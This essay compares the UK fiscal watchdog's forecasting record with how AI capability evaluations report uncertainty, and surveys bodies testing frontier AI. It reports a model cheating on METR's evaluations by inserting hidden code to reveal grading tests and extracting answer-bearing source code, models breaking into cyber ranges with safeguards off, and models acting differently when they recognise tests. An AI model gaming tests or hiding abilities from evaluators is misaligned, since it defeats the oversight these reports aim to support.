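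When a conditional forecast misses, the OBR tries in its annual evaluation to separate policy changes and unexpected shocks from things that better modelling could have caught. It labels outright mistakes as errors. The June 2026 evaluation compared three earlier projections of borrowing in 2024–25 with the outcome of £151.9 billion. The table shows, in billions of pounds, how much of each miss came from spending and how much from tax and other receipts. A plus sign means borrowing was higher than projected.

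| Projection made in | Projected borrowing | Effect of spending | Effect of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (pandemic scenario) | 116.0 | +215.8 | −179.8 |
| March 2023 | 85.4 | +101.4 | −35.0 |
| March 2024 | 87.2 | +64.2 | +0.4 |

The oldest projection had the smallest miss, £36 billion, mostly through luck. Unexpected inflation pushed both spending and receipts far above the scenario, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Someone who saw only the totals would think this projection was the most accurate. The March 2024 projection was almost exactly right about receipts but £64 billion too low on spending, partly because a new government decided that autumn to give departments much more money. Persistent inflation and high interest rates also raised spending.

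The OBR also used the evaluation to answer critics. Two academics and the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, had argued that the OBR underestimated how much the extra spending announced in October 2024 would boost demand. The OBR cited their work, compared its forecast with actual growth in 2025, and concluded that it had probably not underestimated the initial boost. It was judging its own forecast, with results for only one of the five years, and it promised to return to the question.

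The OBR sometimes finds that it was wrong and changes its methods. After energy prices jumped in 2022, inflation lasted longer than it had forecast, in part because wages rose more than expected. It has since changed its assumption about how energy prices feed through to other prices. Energy prices have now jumped again, which will test the new assumption. LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* reports that the OBR raised its forecast of inflation in 2027 from 2 to 3.4 per cent. Anyone will be able to check by early 2028 whether it raised the forecast enough.

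In 2023 the OBR reviewed its forecasts since 2010. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the review found that the OBR had been about as accurate as outside forecasters, and that its forecasts of national income and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. The comparison with the Treasury is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two made their forecasts in different years, and some years are harder to forecast than others.

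Lydia Prieg, the New Economics Foundation's chief economist, accepted in evidence to MPs that the OBR forecasts well up to three years ahead, but said it struggles at four or five. Fiscal targets have often depended on those later years. Curtice told the same hearing that the OBR's medium-term forecasts had been too optimistic, partly because it had to accept the government's spending plans.

The OBR does poorly in some short-term league tables, and came joint last in a recent Sunday Times ranking of forecasts for the year. But Curtice noted that its November forecasts use information from October, so rivals who finish in December have an advantage.

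The OBR's forecasting record is worst on productivity, the amount workers produce. In 2010 it expected productivity growth to return to its long-run average of slightly more than 2 per cent a year. Miles, giving the figures from memory, told MPs that the OBR later cut its forecast from 2.2 per cent to 1.7, then 1.5, 1.3 and, in November 2025, 1 per cent. He counted five cuts in all. Aikman cites an Institute for Fiscal Studies estimate that each cut of 0.1 percentage points adds about £7 billion to annual borrowing by the end of the parliament, so going from 1.3 to 1 per cent would add about £21 billion.

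Every cut went the same way, but the misses are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors would be. Five-year forecasts made in successive years overlap, so one long slump can make many of them wrong. The Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made the same mistake, according to Aikman, though the OBR was usually among the more optimistic. Miles defended the delay in cutting the figure. He argued that a bank's economists can change their minds with little consequence, while a change by the OBR alters the government's fiscal position, so the OBR should wait for clearer evidence. Prieg sees this caution as a fault of the system, because a body that makes the official forecast needs so much evidence before it changes its model that it adapts too slowly.

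Aikman would remove most of the OBR's discretion by tying its figure to the median of outside forecasts. This would make revisions easier to predict and harder to call political, but it would not have prevented the long series of optimistic forecasts, because most outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. He also considers using a moving average of recent productivity growth, which would have adapted to the slump sooner but misled the OBR after a sudden break such as the pandemic.

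Agreement with outside forecasters is similarly limited as evidence that the CBO's estimates are right. Elmendorf recalled that in 2025 the CBO expected a large tax and spending bill to have very little effect on growth, while the White House predicted a huge effect. Estimates from at least three outside organisations were all close to the CBO's. This is good evidence that the CBO had not adjusted its estimate to suit either party. It does not show that the estimate was right, because forecasters who use similar methods can make the same mistake, as they did when forecasting British productivity.

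### Whether openness or independence does the work

Governments with fiscal watchdogs seem to borrow more cheaply. Drawing on cross-country studies, Curtice and colleagues estimate that effective fiscal rules, monitored by an independent watchdog, lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. Applied to the UK's debt of roughly £3.1 trillion, that would save £37 billion to £55 billion a year, compared with the OBR's cost of about £6 million.

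The saving is an estimate for the rules and the watchdog together, so the OBR can't be credited with all of it. Separating their effects would require comparing countries with similar rules, some with a watchdog and some without. The calculation also applies the lower rate to the whole debt at once, but much government debt has an interest rate fixed years ago, so a real saving would build up gradually. And countries that adopt strict rules and set up watchdogs may already have politicians whom lenders trust. The evidence for combining rules with scrutiny is stronger than the evidence for a precise UK figure.

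The effect of openness is even harder to isolate. When the UK set up the OBR in 2010, independent economists took over the forecast and the public began to see far more of the detail behind it, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the effects of the two changes. The tax cuts of September 2022 present a similar problem, because investors lost both an independent check and a published forecast while also reacting to the cuts themselves.

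Van Geest said the OBR is "far more transparent" than the CPB ever was, yet Dutch politicians and voters believe the CPB, perhaps because it has been forecasting since 1945. The CBO also earned some of its standing through its conduct. In the late 1970s, when Democrats controlled Congress and had appointed its first director, it published what people took to be a very negative review of proposals by President Carter, a Democrat. Elmendorf recalled that members of Congress were surprised that the CBO meant what it said about independence.

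Both cases suggest that a watchdog can win trust without publishing as much as the OBR does, if it has decades to show that it will disappoint the people who appointed it. A new body has no such record, so openness is most valuable in its early years, because publishing its working lets outsiders check its judgements straight away.

However, a body can publish only the information it has. Tom Josephs, another member of the OBR's committee, told MPs that the OBR can be so open because it produces the official forecast, which gives it access to government information that a watchdog commenting from outside would not get. An AI body would be in the same position as that watchdog.

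### One number and a pass mark

Fan charts have not stopped people from treating the central forecast as a fact. Clift said the OBR is very clear about uncertainty but that its caveats get lost once the media have a number. For example, the OBR's summary of its October forecast, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026), gave no figure for the government's headroom and described the margin as "small relative to risks around the forecast", but Investment Week put the £15 billion figure in its headline.

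Julian Jessop, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, told MPs that errors of 1 per cent in both revenue and spending could add about £30 billion to the deficit, twice October's headroom. Miles told the later hearing that £5 billion of headroom might mean a 51 per cent chance of meeting a target, and a £5 billion shortfall a 49 per cent chance. His percentages were illustrative, but a rough calculation supports his point. If forecast errors were normally distributed and typically as large as the £65 billion miss from March 2024, headroom of £5 billion would give a 53 per cent chance of success and October's £15 billion would give 59 per cent, though newspapers would report the first as a narrow pass and the second as a comfortable one.

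Replacing the number with something vaguer has not worked well. The Institute for Fiscal Studies proposed rating the public finances with a set of traffic lights, and the OBR included something similar in its spring 2026 report. Van Geest was sceptical because the CPB had used arrows instead of decimals to assess Dutch election manifestos, and parties soon realised that a gain of 0.1 was enough for an upward arrow. Small differences mattered as much as before, but readers could no longer see how small they were.

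The trouble comes largely from rules that test only whether the central forecast is above or below zero, and so ignore the range shown in a fan chart. Elmendorf suggested writing some tolerance into the rule, so that a target of 100 becomes 100 plus or minus 5 per cent. The Lords committee wants governments to keep much larger margins to allow for unavoidable forecast errors. Curtice raised the possibility of planning around a deliberately cautious forecast, since bad news tends to bring bigger surprises than good news. Larger margins are the better remedy because they leave the forecast unbiased and make the caution a choice that ministers have to defend. None of these critics gave a good reason to stop publishing the central forecast, which is needed to measure the errors later.

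### Whether repeated errors destroy credibility

When a public body publishes its errors, opponents can use them against it. When the June 2026 evaluation came out, Sledge (2026), in *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*, called the shortfall an "OBR blunder" in his headline. Part of the shortfall came from Reeves's own decision to spend more, which the OBR could not have assumed in advance.

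Haigh made a more careful argument in February. The OBR had just missed a monthly forecast of government revenue by £6 billion, about two months after making it, and she asked why ministers should rely on its forecasts for five years ahead. But revenue arrives unevenly through the year, so a payment that comes in a month early can make a monthly forecast wrong without changing the year's total. The OBR's productivity forecasts would have supported her argument better, because they were wrong in the same direction for years.

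Even so, the OBR has kept the confidence of many people who know its errors well. Haigh herself does not want to abolish it. Both parliamentary committees that examined it in 2026 defended its role, and the people van Geest interviewed for her review told her privately that they considered it independent and impartial. Most of these people work in or around economic policy, so their views are weak evidence of whether the wider public trusts the OBR.

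The OBR seems to keep that confidence because others can check its explanations for its errors. It has made large mistakes, but critics have struggled to show that it made them to please a minister. Its optimism about productivity made chancellors' targets easier to meet for years, and a less open body would have found it harder to answer the charge that this was the purpose. The OBR could point to the reasons it had given at the time, its published scenarios of weaker productivity, and other institutions that made the same mistake.

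Parliament also requires the OBR to evaluate its forecasts every year, including the years when they look worst. An AI developer that reviews its past predictions voluntarily can skip those years.

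## How to state uncertainty about AI capability and risk

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Readers who doubt this result need to know how the testers set up the models, because the same model can do much better or worse under different conditions. They could then question the setup, as they can already question the energy price assumptions behind an OBR forecast.

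### What a report on a test has to state

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that testers use for practice attacks. The table fills in the items a public report on such a test would need. The details come from AISI, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and a Greek news report, Enikos' *Δύο μοντέλα της OpenAI «έσπασαν» σε λίγες ώρες το δυσκολότερο τεστ κυβερνοασφάλειας*. The harness is the software around a model in a test, such as its tools, memory and retry rules. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.

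| Item | Entry for Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and, for comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Harness | A Linux machine with access to the network but no login details |
| Elicitation effort | One objective and no human help; GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours |
| Number of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and an equipment fault ended the other |
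| Scoring rule | The model must recover the scrambled password of the administrator account in the research part of the network |
| Gap between test and real harm | No human defenders, no real users, no cloud services, and a narrow goal |

A model's name is not enough to identify it. AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, that had the same name but performed better.

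Readers need the entry for safeguards to interpret the result. A test with safeguards off shows what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or got past its filters, but not what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. A body checking a risk claim would often need tests with safeguards both on and off, because a developer may accept that its model is dangerous but argue that the safeguards keep the risk low.

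The scoring rule has to be explicit because GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 92 per cent if AISI counts the interrupted run as a failure and 100 per cent if AISI leaves it out. Leaving it out is reasonable when the fault had nothing to do with the model, but would be misleading if long, difficult runs crashed more often than easy ones, because the average would then omit the attempts most likely to fail.

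A report should also explain whether each caveat makes the result more likely to be an underestimate or an overestimate. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security lists better tools, bigger budgets and human guidance as things that could improve the results. But some conditions made the task easier. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended, and the testers had switched off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. "Floor" is therefore a fair description of what the models could do with more help on this network, but the test did not measure how much damage they would do to real companies.

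### From a test score to real harm

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating AISI's result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks. That judgement required assumptions about attackers and defenders that the test did not examine.

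Engineers can set out such assumptions with fault trees and event trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and works forwards, with a probability at each branch.

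Here is an invented event tree for hacking. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use a model against companies. They get past its safeguards in 5 per cent of attempts, the model then breaks into the network 20 per cent of the time, and it goes undetected for long enough to do serious damage in 10 per cent of those cases. The expected number of damaging attacks is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1 a year.

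If each percentage could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anything from one attack in 27 years to 27 a year. Better testing would narrow the second percentage but leave the other two as uncertain as before. The steps also depend on one another, since a model that is unusually good at breaking in may be good at hiding too. Jackson and colleagues discuss representing such links with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one probability depends on another. These networks still require numbers that experts find hard to estimate reliably.

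According to Epoch AI, some sceptics argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the model's abilities, because safeguards, alert defenders or a lack of interested criminals could each explain why no catastrophe occurred.

### How the treatment of cheating changed a time horizon

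A time horizon measures the length of task a model can handle, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the measure is not continuous running time. The model might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or in a day.

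To estimate it, testers run a model on many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results. A simple version is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds 80 per cent of the time at three-hour tasks, because 1/(1 + 3/12) is 0.8. Headlines of "12 hours" and "3 hours" could therefore describe the same model, so a report has to state the success rate along with the horizon.

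METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

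| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The figures differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can greatly shift the end of the curve.

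All three ways of scoring runs where the model cheated have problems. Marking them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Marking them as successes gives credit for finding an answer key, which most real jobs do not have. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful to METR.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible way to report the result, because readers who saw only the ordinary-looking 11.3 hours from METR's standard method would not have known that another defensible rule gave six times as much.

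### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the goal and the rules, and it scores better if it needs fewer moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using OpenAI-designed features. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains little of the gap, since at maximum effort the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, the Standard harness score fell to 17.5 per cent, while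 the Provider Adapter score was at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI obviously prefers a harness that suits its own models, but outsiders could test its explanation, and ARC Prize's later results with Astra support it.

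Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW did the same in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison was 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement in one generation of models.

ARC Prize now publishes a Standard harness score to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and a Provider Adapter score to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A body assessing danger should give more weight to the higher score, since an attacker will use whatever tools work best. The strength of a developer's claim that its model cannot do something is limited by the quality of the best harness anyone has tried.

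Comparisons with people need the same care. ARC Prize states that humans can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. Both can be true because a person who solves a game but wastes many moves loses points.

### How much ten attempts can show

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to tell whether the model became twice as good.

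If a model's true success rate is p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. An exact 95 per cent interval uses this formula to find the true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate at which a model would get three or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is about 7 per cent. The upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time, about 65 per cent. For 6 in 10 the interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

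The intervals overlap widely, and both checkpoints could have a true success rate of 45 per cent. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to compare the checkpoints directly. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time.

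AISI had other reasons to think the later checkpoint was stronger. That checkpoint completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. AISI also counts the steps a model completes, which gives more information than recording only pass or fail. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for the next best model at the time. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

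GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which is consistent with any true success rate above about 74 per cent. This range accounts only for chance variation between runs of the same test, so it would be no wider if AISI had misconfigured the whole network.

Safety tests often produce the opposite result, a long series of trials without a failure. Suppose a safeguard blocks all of 300 independent attempts to get past it. The highest failure rate consistent with this, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p that solves

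(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which is about 1 per cent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. If users then made a million similar attempts, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 successes, and showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The attempts in a real test are rarely independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests provide much less information than 300 different attacks, and a determined attacker will keep looking for one that works. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this has become more common. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models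 showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### A trend that newer models exceeded

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, using an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government quoted when it presented AISI's first trends report. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. This raised the implied growth in the horizon over a year from a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)) to about 5.9.

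Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on software tasks implied 4.2. This narrow range reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of models. Every AISI estimate used the same set of tasks. Only six of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than twelve. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

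AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. The 2.5 million-token limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. Without it, those models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. Stating all these conditions is clumsy, but a public body should do so in its main findings, because a journalist who shortens the sentence will at least have seen the conditions being left out.

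陈 (2026) reports in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that AISI kept raising its forecasts of AI hacking ability through 2026. Like the OBR's repeated cuts to its productivity forecast, these repeated upward revisions may be a sign of adjusting too slowly, but they are not proof.

### Scoring a forecast

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong, but it was a good kind of prediction because it had a deadline and anyone could check it. Stating a probability would have made it more useful, since a forecaster who was 60 per cent sure made a smaller mistake than one who was 99 per cent sure.

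The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

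The questions and forecasts in this table are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model solve a new cyber range by June? | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| Will a developer withdraw a model over a safety fault? | No | 10% | 30% |
| Will outsiders get past a new filter within a month? | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| Will a downloadable model match today's best by December? | Yes | 20% | 50% |
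| Will a model pass a sabotage test in every run? | No | 10% | 30% |
| Brier score | | 0.136 | 0.122 |

The bold forecaster did better on four of the five questions but worse overall, because the miss on the fourth question added (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, to their total before averaging. Five questions are too few to show who is the better forecaster, and scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions.

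The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty. An analytic body that published its scores would have little to gain from sounding more confident than it was, or from saying "50 per cent" to avoid committing to a view.

### How the International AI Safety Report words weak evidence

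Much of what governments want to know about AI is too uncertain to express as a precise probability. The *International AI Safety Report* is one model for writing about such uncertainty. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no specific policy recommendations.

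Bengio and colleagues start from the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so governments risk choosing bad policies if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The report therefore distinguishes between kinds of evidence. Some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support. For others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

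The writers match their wording to the evidence. AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help novices make biological weapons, which is a much weaker claim than saying the models would help. Real-world use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread". Where experts disagree, the writers set out each position and its reasoning. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

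Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, a problem that has been called the "evaluation gap". Test scores often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than a test, but a model may also hide a dangerous ability when it recognises that it is being tested.

This style is honest, but some of the claims are hard to check afterwards. The summary calls it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Almost any outcome would fit, and the summary gives no probabilities for the three paths. The report also includes capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which give later readers more to test.

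Such a report also needs a prominent date. Its evidence stops in December 2025, and it describes AI agents as reliably completing some programming tasks that take people about half an hour. Six months later, METR was arguing over whether a model's time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours, although METR's measure requires only a 50 per cent success rate, a lower standard than "reliably". In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until the year before the report came out. A public body would have to update its judgements more than once a year.

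### Catastrophes that nobody can score

The OBR can base its fan charts on past errors, but a body that estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe would have no such record. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first forecaster would have given this outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent, so it provides little evidence for either estimate over the other. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one, and AI models would have changed greatly long before then.

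The methods used to assess risk in nuclear reactors are of limited use for general-purpose AI models. Jackson and colleagues explain that these methods only work if engineers can list in advance the main ways a system might fail. General-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. One adaptation they describe gives a band of risk instead of a single probability, and records the assumptions behind it.

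A body can often score forecasts of the steps leading to a catastrophe even when it cannot score a forecast of the catastrophe itself. In the invented hacking example, it could forecast how long a new safeguard will last, whether a model will solve a range with human defenders, or how many companies will report AI-assisted break-ins next year. Another forecast could draw on the Yicai report. AISI estimates that downloadable models usually trail the best ones by four to six months, and the National Cyber Security Centre concludes that they are likely to have similar hacking abilities in 2027. A body could use these findings to forecast a 70 per cent chance that a downloadable model will solve Zero Energy by the end of June, and publish its score in July.

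A good record on such questions would not prove that the body was right about catastrophe, because the last step from many break-ins to a national disaster would remain untested. A bad record would be more informative, because if the body repeatedly misjudged when models would pass its own tests, ministers would have good reason to doubt its estimates of anything harder.

Warnings can also change the outcome. If a body forecasts a wave of attacks and companies improve their defences in time, the forecast will look like a false alarm. An AI body could make its forecasts conditional, as the OBR does. It could publish one forecast of the number of attacks if defences stay as they are, and another if companies fix known weaknesses within a set time. It would then score only the forecast whose conditions came true.

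## Public bodies that already examine frontier AI

AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test Astra with its safeguards off, and no British law required OpenAI to cooperate. Most public bodies that examine frontier AI depend on developers in the same way. The main exception is the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine companies that refuse.

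In the table, Executive Order 14409 is President Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing models before release, and the RAISE Act is a New York law on frontier AI developers.

| Body | Legal basis | Who directs it | Access to models | Duty to publish | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; ministers created it | Cabinet Office ministers | Voluntary agreements | None | Nothing |
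| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | Commerce secretary | Voluntary agreements | No general duty | Nothing |
| US reviews under Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order | Director of the National Security Agency has the final say | The government asks for up to 30 days | None; the threshold is secret | Nothing on paper |
| EU AI Office | AI Act of 2024 | European Commission | A right to demand it | A list of the models with the greatest risks | Documents, access, changes to a model or its withdrawal |
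| New York testing centre | Governor's initiative | Two interim academic directors | Whatever is public | None announced | Nothing |
| New York oversight office | RAISE Act | State Department of Financial Services | Works from developers' reports | An annual report | Safety documents and incident reports |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Its 40 members | None | An annual report | Nothing |

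### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper explained that most evaluations of the strongest systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. A government tester would be free of commercial pressure and could use the secret knowledge that some national security tests require.

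The same paper stated that the institute would not regulate, declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. This kept testing separate from the power to stop a release. Companies would share information voluntarily, so the institute had no right to see a model.

In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a conference in Munich that he was renaming the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's founding paper had included biased outputs and effects on democracy among its first priorities for testing. Kyle also wrote that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing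 models from any country, and had launched a team there to study criminal misuse.

These changes may have been sensible, since no organisation can test for everything and other programmes in Kyle's department dealt with bias. But he made them on his own authority and told MPs afterwards, whereas a chancellor needs the Commons' approval even to change the OBR's guidance.

Another reorganisation followed in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, together with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use more AI. The ministers who promote AI therefore still oversee the body that looks for its dangers. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned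 that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

Some of AISI's leaders also have close ties to the government. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to AISI's description of itself. Her dual role probably helps AISI's findings reach the prime minister quickly, but it also means that one of his policy advisers helps run the organisation whose evidence he uses to judge that policy.

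AISI received £66 million a year, about ten times the OBR's budget, and had more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### When access stopped

This money did not give AISI a right to test anything. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

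Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. "Declined" may be unfair to Anthropic, which was doing what its own government asked. AISI could not test the model in either case, and outsiders could not tell how much of the decision was Anthropic's.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December AISI was publishing results for OpenAI's newest models.

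The interruption seems to have lasted only weeks. But a test before release is most useful while the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch, and that period is short, so a gap of a few weeks can mean that a model gets no such test.

AISI also has a reason to be tactful, because its access is voluntary and a harsh report on one model could lose it access to the next. There is no sign that it has softened a result, and it named Anthropic in its September letter. But readers can't rule out softening, because AISI decides what to publish and has no duty to list the tests it keeps private.

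### The promised AI bill

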